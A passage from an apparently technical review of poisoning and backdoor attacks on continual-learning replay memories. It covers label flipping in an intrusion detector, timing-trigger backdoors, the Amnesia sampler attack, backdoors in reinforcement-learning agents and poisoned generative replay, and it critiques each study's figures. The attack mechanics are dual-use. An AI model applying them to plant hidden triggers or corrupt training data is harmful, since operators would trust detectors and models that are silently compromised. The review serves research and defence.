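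The loss also explains why the model still recognized the new classes. The memory contains no flows from these classes, and no exemplar has their labels, so the replay term does not directly conflict with training on the new flows. Replaying the altered memory also trained the model, correctly, not to assign old traffic to the new classes.

How easily an operator would notice the damage therefore depends on what they test. If they checked only the newest classes after each update, the detector would seem to work well. Testing older classes might not reveal the damage either if the operator had deleted the old data and used the memory for the test, because they would be comparing the model's output with the false labels.

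The collapse might also be less complete in practice. Ariffin and colleagues ran both attacks only in a setting where benign traffic appears in the first stage and never returns, but a working detector receives benign traffic all the time. When they included benign traffic in every stage, the detector without memory finished at 0.7707 accuracy instead of 0.0052. Correctly labelled benign flows would presumably also offset some of the damage from flipped labels, which would make the attack harder to spot.

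### A hidden rule in the memory

The second attack plants a backdoor. The attacker alters the timing features of some exemplars to form a fixed pattern, the trigger, and stores them as benign. The attacker can later give hostile traffic the same pattern by controlling packet timing.

Most exemplars keep their true features and labels, so replay still preserves the old classes. From the altered exemplars, the model also learns that flows with a particular timing pattern are benign. If the pattern is rare in ordinary traffic, the model can fit both sets of exemplars, and replay reinforces the added rule at each later stage. Flipped labels, by contrast, replace all the correct information the memory holds about old classes.

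The paper is inconsistent about which exemplars the attacker alters. In its description of the attack, the attacker sets their labels to benign, which suggests that they were originally hostile flows. But its discussion of the results refers to overwriting the timing features of benign exemplars. An auditor could find false labels in the memory in the first case but not in the second, where every label is true.

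### How often the trigger worked

After each stage, Ariffin and colleagues picked one of the attack classes seen so far and added the trigger to some of its test flows. They estimated the attack success rate as follows:

(flows of that class the poisoned model called benign − flows of that class a clean model called benign) / triggered flows added in that round

| Memory size | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
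|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150% | 100% | 220% |
| 5% | 100% | 95.1% | 199% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 100% |

Three of the nine values exceed 100%, which is impossible for a true success rate. The paper gives two reasons. With few triggered flows, ordinary differences between two trained models can outnumber them. The test program also left earlier triggers in place, so a class that came up twice had two rounds of triggered flows in the numerator but only one in the denominator.

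This explanation can be checked against the flow counts. The first value is based on 20 triggered flows, 1% of the GoldenEye test set. The other values fit the same rule, since 95.1% is 97 of 102 flows and 95.6% is 196 of 205. The 199% is then 203 flows divided by 102, which becomes 99.5% when the denominator includes both rounds. But the 220% is 44 flows divided by 20, which is still 110% with both rounds included, so chance differences between models must have contributed.

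The last value is the most convincing: the model classified about 4,600 triggered Hulk flows as benign. The true success rate was probably high throughout, but these are indirect estimates, and recording the model's classification of each triggered flow would have been simple. The test also used edited records, so it does not show whether the timing pattern would survive delays on a real network.

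### Accuracy and macro-F1 as warning signs

The leftover triggers seem to have lowered the published accuracy as well. With the 10% memory, accuracy was 0.9776 under the backdoor and 0.9994 without it, a difference of about 4,960 flows. By the rule above, the test set contained about 4,940 triggered flows, and the model classified nearly all of them as benign. These flows therefore appear to account for almost the entire drop. Accuracy on clean traffic was probably about 0.999, which would make the backdoor even harder to notice than the paper suggests.

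Ariffin and colleagues describe macro-F1 as the only overall score that changes under the backdoor. Compared with clean runs at the same memory sizes, it rose by 0.033 at 1% and fell by 0.024 at 5% and 0.102 at 10%. The clean runs differ from one another in macro-F1 by up to 0.067.

One cause of this instability is Heartbleed, which has only two test flows but counts for an eighth of the score. Missing one lowers the score by about 0.04, and missing both lowers it by 0.125. The triggered flows account for only about 0.02 of the drop at 10%, and a few errors involving Heartbleed could account for most of the rest.

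Macro-F1 is useful for noticing that a detector no longer recognizes a rare class, but it is poor at revealing backdoors. A clean test set contains no triggers, so no score calculated on it can show how the model responds to one.

Both attacks were tested on one dataset, with one model design and one random seed. The collapse after label flipping is too large to be chance, and its cause is clear from the loss. The backdoor result is less certain because of how the study estimated success. More seriously, the experiments varied the size of the memory but never the share of its labels that the attacker flipped, so the study reveals little about an attacker who can alter only a few labels.

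### Smaller doses

The best evidence on partial label changes comes from Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*. They trained DER++ on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and replaced the labels of some examples entering the memory with random labels from the same task. A model without any memory reached 9.3% accuracy on this benchmark. The last column uses that figure as a baseline to show how much of the memory's benefit the false labels removed.

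| Labels changed (probable dose) | Final accuracy | Share of the memory's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | – |
| 1% | 36.1% | 4% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 21% |
| 25% | 28.7% | 30% |

The share of labels altered is uncertain. The paper prints the values as .01%, .1% and .25%, but its text defines them as probabilities, which would make them 1%, 10% and 25%. The higher values are more plausible. The clean result matches the paper's run with 500 exemplars, where 0.25% would be about one label, and altering one label is very unlikely to lower accuracy by eight points.

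If that is right, the damage grows steadily as more labels are altered, and a few wrong labels do not cause a collapse. DER++ may suffer less than plain ER because, unlike plain ER, it also stores the model's earlier outputs, which presumably still pointed to the right class.

In *BBR-Net*, Ullah, Choi and Kim (2026) tested a subtler kind of damage on a model that outlines structures of the heart in ultrasound images. Each exemplar comes with a mask that marks the correct regions. The model learned one dataset, CAMUS, and then a noisier one, CardiacNet. Between the two, the researchers shifted, shrank or enlarged the regions in the stored CAMUS masks. They left the original training masks unchanged, so any harm could come only from replay.

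Accuracy here is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct region to 1 for a perfect match. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Damage to stored masks | CAMUS, after learning CardiacNet | Forgetting on CAMUS | CardiacNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | 0.011 | 0.748 |
| Moderate | 0.875 | 0.025 | 0.750 |
| Severe | 0.848 | 0.052 | 0.758 |

Forgetting rose almost fivefold, but a model without any memory scored only 0.320 on CAMUS. Even severe damage removed only about 7% of the memory's benefit, probably because a distorted mask still covers much of the right region. The score on the new dataset rose slightly, so here too an operator who tested only the latest task would not notice the damage.

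### Lost entries and faulty hardware

Losing exemplars seems to do less harm than corrupting them. A missing entry leaves the learner with less past experience to train on, but it does not teach the learner anything false. *Hybrid Belief Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Coordinated Spatial Exploration* (2026) describes a test in which researchers discarded up to 80% of new experiences before they reached a replay memory. Performance declined gradually across five random seeds.

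Hardware faults could corrupt stored data without an attacker, especially on small devices that learn locally. No published experiment appears to have put random bit errors into a replay memory. The closest work is *RobustNCL* (2026), which deals with temporary memory faults in a continual learner but applies them to the network's weights.

*A TinyML Platform for On-Device Continual Learning with Quantized Latent Replays* (2021) reports a minimal loss of accuracy when a device stores its replay data as 8-bit numbers, a quarter of the usual size. Stored data can therefore tolerate some imprecision, but this result is little evidence of how faults affect accuracy. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step on a scale of 256, whereas an error in the most significant bit moves it by 128 steps.

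### Rewriting an agent's experience

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from records of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Many agents keep these records in a replay memory, and an attacker who can edit the records can plant a backdoor. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) did this in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* by changing the agent's record of its actions.

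Suppose a simulated car drives forward and earns a good reward. An attacker adds a trigger to the recorded view and changes the recorded action from "forward" to "turn right". The agent then learns that turning right earns a good reward whenever the trigger appears, even though it never made that turn. In the Atari games Frogger and Pacman, altering 0.3% of the recorded steps produced an attack success rate of 100% over five random seeds and had little effect on normal play. The attack was less effective on a highway-merging task, where altering 10% of the steps produced a 62% success rate.

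*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), an earlier attack by the same team, reached 100% success in six environments by altering observations and rewards. Such a backdoor can be hard to see in an agent's behaviour, but the attack often needs rewards far outside the normal range, which a simple check of the data would catch. When the team later kept rewards within the normal range, the attack's success in Frogger fell to zero at the same 0.3% dose.

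These results show that a backdoor can require few false records, but they are weaker evidence about long-lived memories. The agents learned single tasks with PPO, an algorithm that trains on recent episodes and then discards them. A replay memory would keep a false record for longer, but it would also keep more genuine records alongside it.

Write access may also be hard to obtain. According to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), such attacks often require malware that can reach the working memory of the victim's machine. An exemplar store kept on a disk or shared server between updates could be an easier target, because the attacker would not have to act during training.

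## What happens when only the choice of what to replay is altered?

An attacker who cannot change the stored exemplars may still be able to choose which ones the learner replays. Sharshar and colleagues tested this with an attack called Amnesia, which controls only the sampler. In most of their experiments, the learner lost between two fifths and half of its accuracy, although every stored image and label stayed intact. The published figures do not make clear what caused this loss. Inspecting the memory would not reveal such an attack, but signed logs or verifiable sampling might.

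### The objective, with three classes

An honest sampler replays each class roughly in proportion to its share of the memory. Amnesia gives each class a score *u* for how much harm extra replay of that class is expected to do, and then chooses the class mix *p* that maximises

*u*₁*p*₁ + *u*₂*p*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*p*ₙ

while keeping *p* within a set distance of the memory's own mix. In the experiments, a class's score is a running average of the model's loss on its replayed exemplars, and the limit is 0.1.

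The attack has two versions. One measures distance by total variation, which is the share of the batch that has changed class. The other uses KL divergence, which is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*p*₀) over the classes, where *p* is a class's share of the batch and *p*₀ is its share of the memory.

Suppose the memory holds equal numbers of cats, dogs and ships, with average losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the sampler replays 30 exemplars at each step. Replaying 10 of each, as in the memory's own mix, gives an average score of 1.0. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the sampler swap three exemplars for ones from another class. Replacing three cats with three ships raises the score most, giving a mix of 7, 10 and 13 and a score of 1.1. The KL divergence of this mix is only 0.03, so a KL limit of 0.1 would allow a larger shift, for instance to 5, 10 and 15.

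The batch has a fixed size, so replaying more ships leaves room for fewer cats, and the model may start to forget cats. But a high loss often means that the model is already forgetting a class, and replaying that class more should help the model remember it. The method is guaranteed to find the mix with the highest score, but that mix does not necessarily cause the most forgetting.

### The reported damage

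Sharshar and colleagues attacked ER, ER-ACE, DER++ and SCR, a method that trains the network to place images of the same class close together. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CORe50 (50 classes of everyday objects) and 100 classes from Tiny-ImageNet. The memory held 500 exemplars, and the learner replayed 50 of them at each step beside 64 new images. All training settings were the same with and without the attack, and the results are averages over five seeds. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

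| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, KL version | Accuracy, total-variation version | Backward transfer, no attack → KL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 50.4% | 29.3% | 25.1% | −55.1 → −82.7 |
| SCR | 59.6% | 31.1% | 28.9% | −38.9 → −78.2 |
| DER++ | 64.0% | 33.1% | 30.7% | −29.1 → −69.1 |
| ER-ACE | 65.2% | 34.2% | 32.3% | −15.2 → −56.9 |

Across all four benchmarks, the KL version removed 36% to 53% of each learner's accuracy. For comparison, when Buzzega and colleagues cut ER's memory from 500 exemplars to 200, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13 points. Amnesia lowered ER's accuracy by 21 points with all 500 exemplars still in memory.

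Final accuracy and backward transfer together also give the model's average accuracy on the tasks just after learning each one. With five tasks, this is final accuracy minus four fifths of backward transfer. For ER, it was 94.5% without the attack and 95.5% with it, and it rose slightly for the other three methods too. The attack therefore left the learning of new tasks intact, as label flipping apparently also did in the intrusion detector.

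The same calculation gives impossible accuracies for CORe50. With ten tasks, the scores for ER imply an average accuracy of 102.7% without the attack and 108.5% with it. In all 16 attacked runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the reported standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is about 1% of the mean, a pattern that independent runs would be very unlikely to produce.

Sharshar and colleagues also compared Amnesia with three earlier attacks that alter training data. Final accuracy was 15.8% under PACOL, 19.6% under targeted poisoning, 25.5% under BrainWash and 29.3% under Amnesia, which had the worst backward transfer of the four. The attacks assume very different kinds of access. The *BrainWash* attacker (Abbasi et al., 2024), for example, has the model's parameters and the latest task's data, and faces no limit on the class mix. The comparison is also labelled task-incremental, but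 Amnesia's 29.3% is the same figure as in the main results, and guessing would score 50% on tasks with two classes.

### Why larger memories made it worse

Larger memories strengthened the attack. Extra clean exemplars can outweigh a false label, but they do not help against a biased sampler because the attacker decides which exemplars the learner sees.

The effect is probably due in part to the larger batches replayed from larger memories, since replaying a higher percentage of a 500-exemplar memory also increased forgetting.

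Replaying more genuine data can, in principle, cause more forgetting. In *Replay can provably increase forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen in linear regression, in some cases even when the replayed examples are chosen at random. They saw similar behaviour in neural networks, and found that the outcome depends heavily on which examples the learner replays.

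### A small shift and a large loss

The small size of the shift is harder to explain. For ER on CIFAR-10, the reported KL divergence was at most 0.005 in 95% of batches, a twentieth of the limit. By Pinsker's inequality, no more than two or three of the 50 replayed exemplars in each of those batches were swapped for exemplars of another class. If the memory holds ten classes equally, at most one was, because swapping one gives a divergence of 0.004 and swapping two gives 0.008.

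For the total-variation version, which did more damage, the reported figure of 0.005 equals a quarter of one exemplar, so the class mix hardly changed in 95% of batches. The other 5% cannot raise the average much. Even if the KL version used its whole limit in those batches, the average change would be only about three exemplars per batch.

Ordinary random sampling deviates much more than this. Fifty random draws from ten equal classes have an average KL divergence of about 0.08, and about eight exemplars would have to change class to make the split even. Random deviations average out over many batches, while an attacker can favour the same classes every time. But moving one exemplar per batch cuts the replay of one class by only a fifth, which seems far too little to halve the accuracy of the whole model.

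The reported divergences may be wrong. By the paper's own formula, the KL version reaches its limit whenever the class scores differ, so the divergence should be close to 0.1. At that divergence, up to 11 of the 50 exemplars could change class.

The CIFAR-100 figures are even harder to accept. By the last task, the memory holds 90 old classes, so a batch of 50 must leave out at least 40 of them. If the classes are equally common, the divergence is at least ln(90/50), or 0.59, but the paper reports 0.004 for ER.

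Even a shift that used the full limit might not explain the 33 points of accuracy that ER-ACE lost under the total-variation version of the attack. With ten equal classes, a total variation of 0.1 would let the attacker drop one class completely. *Learn the Time to Learn* (2022) notes that a class-incremental learner's accuracy falls to 0% on tasks it never replays, but losing one class of ten would directly lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points.

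### Class mix or choice of examples

Amnesia also changes which exemplars the learner sees within each class, favouring those with a high recorded loss. The class mix could therefore stay almost the same while the learner trained on a very different selection of images.

A sampler like this might leave much of the memory unused. An exemplar's recorded loss dates from the last time the learner trained on it, so the sampler could keep passing over an exemplar with a low loss long after the model had forgotten it. It would also keep choosing exemplars that the model never fits well. If the learner replayed only five of the 50 exemplars in each class, it would be using only 50 of the 500 in its memory. Counting how often the learner replayed each exemplar would test this guess.

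The ablations, which switch parts of the attack on and off, are suggestive but not conclusive. They all use ER-ACE on CIFAR-10. The table also includes a run in which the attacker relied on class counts that were 500 steps out of date.

| Version | KL divergence, 95th percentile | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 65.2% |
| High-loss examples favoured, no limit on class mix | – | 68.55% |
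| Limit on class mix, no preference for harmful classes | 0.052 | 45.1% |
| Full attack | 0.001 | 34.2% |
| Full attack, outdated class counts | 0.005 | 36.8% |

Among the last three rows, the one with the largest shift in class mix has the least damage. We would expect the opposite if the shift caused the damage.

In the third row, accuracy fell by 20 points even though the sampler had no preference between classes. This is the strangest result, because the paper states that the method then returns the memory's own mix of classes and has no effect. Something in the modified sampler seems to do harm even when it favours no class.

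Favouring high-loss examples alone raised accuracy by about three points. This gain doesn't show that the choice of examples is harmless, because that version had no limit on the class mix and so could change both the mix and the examples. No ablation varies one while holding the other fixed.

The same preference was slightly harmful in another study. *GRASP* (Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, 2023) compared many ways of choosing exemplars on 300 classes of ImageNet photographs. Prioritizing those with the highest loss lowered final accuracy from 68.2% under random choice to 64.6%. Changes of a few points in either direction are much smaller than the 31 points that ER-ACE lost.

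### Clean data in a hostile order

Stronger evidence that a hostile choice of clean data can ruin a model comes from training without replay. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which a network saw its training images. Rearranging whole batches on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%. When they regrouped the images by loss, the model's best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, which it reached in the first epoch, before the rearranging began.

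Order matters because each update changes the model used to compute the next gradient. Over one epoch, the total change is roughly the sum of the gradients at the starting point, which is the same in any order, plus a correction that depends on the order. The correction grows with the square of the learning rate. Shumailov and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. This high rate may have made the attack more effective. On a news classification task, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point.

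They even planted backdoors by choosing clean images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 68% of the time without it, but results varied widely between runs.

In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), a hostile ordering of the first training examples had a milder effect, reducing accuracy modestly by the fifth epoch. In both studies, the attacker also controls all the training data, whereas an attacker using Amnesia controls only the replayed part and the new images arrive in their normal order.

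### An experiment that would settle it

Research on reinforcement learning offers a way to separate the two explanations. Prioritised replay, a common technique in that field, favours experiences that the agent predicted badly. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) grouped the stored experiences by situation and action. They used the priorities to choose a group, then picked an experience from it at random.

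In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid where falling into a hole carried a large penalty. Its success rate late in training was 62% with ordinary prioritised replay, 87% with random choice inside each group and 86% with fully random replay. Prioritised choice within groups therefore caused nearly all of the harm in that test, though tuning the method narrowed some of the gaps in other tests.

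The equivalent experiment for Amnesia needs four versions of the sampler, each replaying 50 exemplars per step:

| | Random choice within each class | High-loss exemplars favoured within each class |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory's own class mix** | Should do no harm | Effect of the examples alone |
| **Amnesia's class mix** | Effect of the class mix alone | Full attack |

If accuracy dropped in the top-left version, there would be an error in the sampler's code or in the comparison with the clean runs. The experimenters should also publish the total class mix for each task, since a small bias in every batch can accumulate. The code for Amnesia is public and a CIFAR-10 run takes about 12 minutes, so running all four versions with five seeds each would take about four hours of computing.

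## Can the memory be corrupted through the training data alone?

An attacker who can only supply training data can probably corrupt a replay memory, because the usual admission rules do not check whether an example is genuine. There is little direct evidence, though, because experimenters rarely report how much poisoned data reached the memory. The clearest demonstration involves learners that replay generated images. Most backdoors that survive later training seem to persist in the model's parameters, so cleaning the memory would probably not remove them.

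### From the data stream into the memory

The learner in the earlier worked example trains on CIFAR-10 as five tasks of 10,000 images, keeps 500 exemplars and adds 50 of them to every batch. Suppose an attacker puts false labels on 100 of the first task's images, or 1% of them.

At the end of the task, the program fills the memory with a random 500 of the 10,000 images. Each poisoned image has a 5% chance of getting in, so the expected number of poisoned exemplars is

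500 × 100/10,000 = 5

The chance that none gets in is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker had altered only ten images, that chance would be 60%.

The program later discards some first-task exemplars at random to make room for new classes, and the learner replays each remaining exemplar about 157 times per task.

| During task | Exemplars from task 1 | Expected number poisoned | Expected replays of poisoned images |
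|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 785 |
| 3 | 250 | 2.5 | 393 |
| 4 | 167 | 1.7 | 262 |
| 5 | 125 | 1.3 | 196 |

In total, the learner replays poisoned images about 1,600 times, compared with the 1,000 times it saw them during the first task. After the last task, one poisoned exemplar remains on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does. The attacker benefits greatly from poisoning early here, since altering 100 images of the fourth task instead would have led to only about 200 replays of poisoned images.

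As with a reservoir, random admission keeps the poison at about 1% of the old data. But replay makes the poison last longer, because without replay the model would tend to forget the false examples along with the rest of the task.

### How the admission rule changes the odds

A class-balanced memory is easier to poison through rare classes. Suppose each class gets 50 slots, and one class has 10,000 genuine examples while another has 100. An attacker who adds 100 false examples to the common class can expect to fill about half a slot, but adding them to the rare class would fill about 25.

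Herding prefers examples close to the class mean, so an attacker who can predict the features can design a poisoned image to match the mean. If four genuine images have one-dimensional features of 2, 3, 6 and 9, their mean is 5. A poisoned image with a feature of 5 leaves the mean unchanged and is picked first, so it also stays in memory longest. Herding may also select images that are simply mislabeled, because iCaRL chooses its exemplars after training on the new classes. By then, the network may have learned to place those images near the class they are labeled as.

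Rules that select examples by their loss can either raise or lower the share of poisoned images in the memory. A mislabeled image usually has a high loss at first. If the chance of admission is proportional to loss, and poisoned images have ten times the loss of clean ones, then 1% poison in the stream becomes about 9% of the memory, or 46 exemplars out of 500. A rule that gave poisoned images a tenth of the usual chance would reduce their expected number to 0.5. Once the model has memorised a false label, however, the loss on that image is close to zero, and a rule that favours high loss will pass over it.

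A model's uncertainty about an image, unlike its loss, does not depend on the image's given label. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" may have a high loss even if the model classifies it confidently as a cat. A rule that prioritises uncertain examples would give this image no advantage, but it would favour images that an attacker had altered to lie near the boundary between two classes.

These are calculations and informed guesses. Nobody appears to have poisoned the same stream under each rule and counted the false exemplars in memory, although the experiment would be simple.

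### Replay amplification

Tim and Simi D (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, expect replay to strengthen a backdoor as well as preserve it. Their argument concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A poisoned exemplar affects the position of every example it is compared with. They argue that replay repeats this effect at each update, so a few poisoned samples in a small memory may come to dominate.

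They report no measurements, and their argument leaves out the clean exemplars, which the learner replays just as often. If one of 50 exemplars in a class is poisoned, it makes up 2% of the examples and appears in 4% of the possible pairs (49 of 1,225). Comparing pairs therefore doubles its share, which is still far too little for it to dominate. The real effect could be larger if the poisoned example produces unusually large gradients, or smaller if the network has already fitted it.

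To measure how much replay amplifies the poison, an experimenter could poison one task and then continue training from the same model twice, once with the memory unchanged and once with the poisoned exemplars replaced by clean ones. Any difference in how long the backdoor lasts would be due to replaying the poisoned exemplars. Most published attacks lack this control, so it is often unclear whether the memory or the model's parameters preserved the poison.

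### Generated images that keep the false label

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, showed how poisoned training data can corrupt deep generative replay, which uses a generator's output instead of stored examples. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker adds a faint trigger to some images of the current task and changes their labels. A small network computes a different trigger for each image, based on the image itself.
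2. The classifier learns to give the false label only when the trigger is present. Ordinary test images have no trigger, so accuracy on the current task stays high.
3. The generator learns to imitate the poisoned data. It reproduces the false labels but loses most of the triggers.
4. During the next task, the classifier trains on generated images that look fairly ordinary and have false labels. It starts to misclassify ordinary images from the earlier task.

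The attacker needs no access to test images, because the backdoor only hides the false labels until the next task begins. Without a backdoor, flipping a quarter of the labels would reveal the attack. When Kang and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onward.

The attack depends on the generator failing to reproduce the trigger. Researchers tested this by training generators on data with varying shares of triggered images, then using a detector to count the triggers in the output. When the trigger was a fixed white square, the output had almost the same share of triggered images as the training data. When the triggers depended on the image, a generator trained on 90% triggered images produced output with only about 40%. The researchers also trained a new classifier on each generator's output. The fixed square still fooled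 that classifier every time, but the image-dependent triggers never did.

The generator easily reproduced shapes that appeared in random colours and positions, so variety alone does not make a generator fail to reproduce a trigger. An image-dependent trigger is harder to reproduce because the generator would have to learn how each trigger depends on the content of its image. Kang and colleagues think this takes more examples and capacity than the generator has, but they leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

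The table shows the damage on handwritten digits, split into five tasks. The decoys are correctly labeled images that carry another image's trigger. They stop the classifier from learning a single trigger that works on every image.

| Images with trigger and false label | Decoys | Accuracy on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | about 25% |
| 15% | 10% | about 30% |
| 5% | 5% | above 70% |
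| 5%, attacker prepares on a different model design | 5% | about 35% |

The last row is odd because an attacker with a less accurate copy of the victim's model did far more damage at the same dose. Results at low doses may vary a lot between runs. At the highest dose on CIFAR-10, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to zero, as it did with no replay.

An outlier filter on the replayed images helped only a little. Even when the filter's setting roughly matched the true share of poisoned images, accuracy on earlier digit tasks fell below 50%.

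In this attack, the poisoning clearly works through replay. A memory of real exemplars would probably behave differently, since it would keep each trigger together with its false label. Kang and colleagues point out that a generator that copied its training data exactly would defeat their purpose, because the model would stay accurate on clean images. But such a generator would also keep teaching the model the backdoor. The same poisoned data could therefore cause forgetting in a learner with a generator and a lasting backdoor in one with exemplars, although Kang and colleagues did not test exemplars.

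### Blocking classes that have not arrived yet

Poison in memory could also interfere with future learning. Kluss and Bunzel tried to make a model fail to learn a class by altering the data of the class before it. They tested iCaRL, ER-ACE and the expandable-network DER (unrelated to DER++), with each model receiving ten classes one at a time.

The simplest attack gives all images of one class the label of a later class. For instance, every handwritten 2 is labeled "9". When the real 9s appear, the learner has to give the same label to images that look quite different. In tests of iCaRL on handwritten digits, the attack lowered accuracy on the later class for every pair of classes tried, by up to 62%.

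A second attack keeps the earlier label but replaces all of its images with images of the later class. Two others leave the labels alone and slightly alter the earlier images, either to pull them towards the later class in the network's features or to push them away. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed:

| Change to the earlier class | Later class, expandable DER | Later class, ER-ACE | Later class, iCaRL |
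|---|---|---|---|
| Labels replaced | Fell by up to 40% | Fell strongly, with one exception | Fell strongly, with one exception |
| Images replaced | Rose once, otherwise about the same | Fell in some cases | Fell in some cases |
| Images pulled closer | No clear change | Slightly lower in 5 of 8 cases, over 20% higher in one | Higher in 5 of 8 cases, lower in 3 |
| Images pushed away | Lower in 4 of 8 cases, much higher in one | Mostly unchanged, much higher in one | Higher in 2 of 8 cases, lower in one |

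Only the replaced labels reliably blocked later classes. The subtle alterations did more harm to the class that contained them, lowering its accuracy by up to 70% in the "pushed away" version. Replacing the images also increased forgetting in all three learners, by up to about 25%.

Kluss and Bunzel succeeded much more consistently when they altered the later class's own images. Accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero for all three learners, although on average they changed fewer than half of its 5,000 training images. This is a strong poisoning attack, but it harms a class while the model is learning it and does not depend on a replay memory.

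The memory may have contributed to the label attack's effect. Every image of the poisoned class had a false label, so every stored exemplar from that class must have had one too, no matter how the system chose which images to store. In iCaRL, stored 2s labeled "9" would also pull the class average used for predictions away from the real 9s.

But the expandable DER, which Kluss and Bunzel do not count as replay-based, had the largest reported drop on CIFAR-10. Changes to the network's parameters alone may explain the effect. The study does not report how much poison reached the memory, and it includes no runs that remove that poison before the later class arrives. The two replacement attacks also alter an entire class, so these results are little evidence of what an attacker could do by inserting only a few examples.

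### Erasing an old task with altered new data

An attacker can also wait until the model has learned a task and then poison the data for later tasks. The obvious method is to add images from the old task with wrong labels. In *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, Li and Ditzler (2022) looked for a less conspicuous method that uses only correctly labeled images from the new task.

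They first compute the gradient that mislabeled old images would produce. Then they make small changes to the new images until

gradient of the loss on (altered new images, true labels) ≈ gradient of the loss on (old images, false labels)

A training step on the altered images moves the parameters in roughly the direction that would erase the old task. Each pixel's brightness changes by at most 10% of the full range.

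Li and Ditzler tested three learners that protect old tasks with importance scores and have no replay memory. One benchmark consisted of handwritten digits, then pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. With a learner called SI, altering 20% of the later tasks' images lowered accuracy on the digits from 66.0% to 53.7%. Inserting mislabeled digits was far more destructive, reducing accuracy to 3.8% at a dose of 10%. (The published figures for the other two learners at the 20% dose are identical to the last digit, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

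In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) extended the method and added deep generative replay. The next table shows accuracy on the first of five tasks after they poisoned 3% of the training data in the last two tasks.

| Benchmark | No attack | Altered new images | Mislabeled old images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 84.7% | 22.4% |
| Split digits | 87.1% | 68.0% | 8.9% |
| House numbers | 71.0% | 65.0% | 20.1% |
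| CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

The attacker in the third column has full access to the model. Attackers who prepared the images on a substitute model did nearly as much damage, and sometimes more, so access to the model does not seem essential. Both kinds of poison had a small effect on CIFAR-10.

Liu and Ditzler were surprised that generative replay did not counter the false memory with a correct one. On rotated digits, 1% mislabeled images cut its accuracy from 93.3% to 49.6%, while the learners with importance scores lost about 10 points or less. One possible reason is that, in the usual version, the previous model labels the generated images, so errors from the fourth task could become training labels in the fifth. An exemplar memory might resist better because it keeps its original labels, but neither study tested one.

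The altered images are harder to find than mislabeled ones, at least among digits. Liu and Ditzler tested several filters, each removing 5% of a dataset in which 1% of the images were poisoned. A filter that removes the images farthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabeled digits but only 8% of the altered ones, hardly better than the 5% that random removal would catch. The difference was less clear on CIFAR-10, where a different filter, working on the network's features, caught 58% of the altered images and 53% of the mislabeled ones.

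### Backdoors that last because of the weights

Ordinary backdoors often fade as a continual learner trains on new tasks. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, designed two that do not. Both need more than the ability to supply data:

- The blind attacker compromises the code that computes the loss. This code adds triggers and false labels during every task, but the attacker never sees the data.
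- The latent attacker controls the training of a single task and hides the backdoor in the parameters that matter most to it. Later tasks train normally.

In the main experiments, the trigger was a black square of 4 × 4 pixels on 5% of the first task's images. Guo and colleagues tested two replay methods. One was deep generative replay. The other, A-GEM, uses stored exemplars to correct any update that would increase the loss on old tasks. These are the results for the larger of their two networks, ResNet-18:

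| Benchmark and method | Accuracy without attack | Success rate, blind | Success rate, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split digits, generative replay | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| Split digits, A-GEM | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Permuted digits, generative replay | 37% | 95% | 91% |
| Permuted digits, A-GEM | 89% | 92% | 85% |
| Split CIFAR-10, generative replay | 64% | 94% | 89% |
| Split CIFAR-10, A-GEM | 91% | 92% | 93% |

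The success rates with A-GEM are the most convincing, because the model trained with it was accurate on clean images. With generative replay on CIFAR-10, the model misclassified over a third of the test images without any trigger, so some of the apparent successes might be ordinary errors.

One comparison suggests that the parameters preserved the latent backdoor. Guo and colleagues trained A-GEM on CIFAR-10 with the backdoor either in important neurons or in random ones. The backdoor survived all five tasks in the important neurons but failed from the second task onward in the random ones, although both learners had a memory. If stored exemplars were enough to preserve the backdoor, its location should have mattered much less.

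Replay may have made a backdoor harder to preserve. In a small network trained on digits, parameters changed more between tasks under the replay method A-GEM (an average of 9.5 on the paper's scale) than under EWC (3.9), a method based on importance scores. Guo and colleagues therefore spread the latent backdoor over more neurons when attacking replay methods. It is also unclear whether the memory contained any poison, since the attack code adds the triggers during training and A-GEM might have stored the original images.

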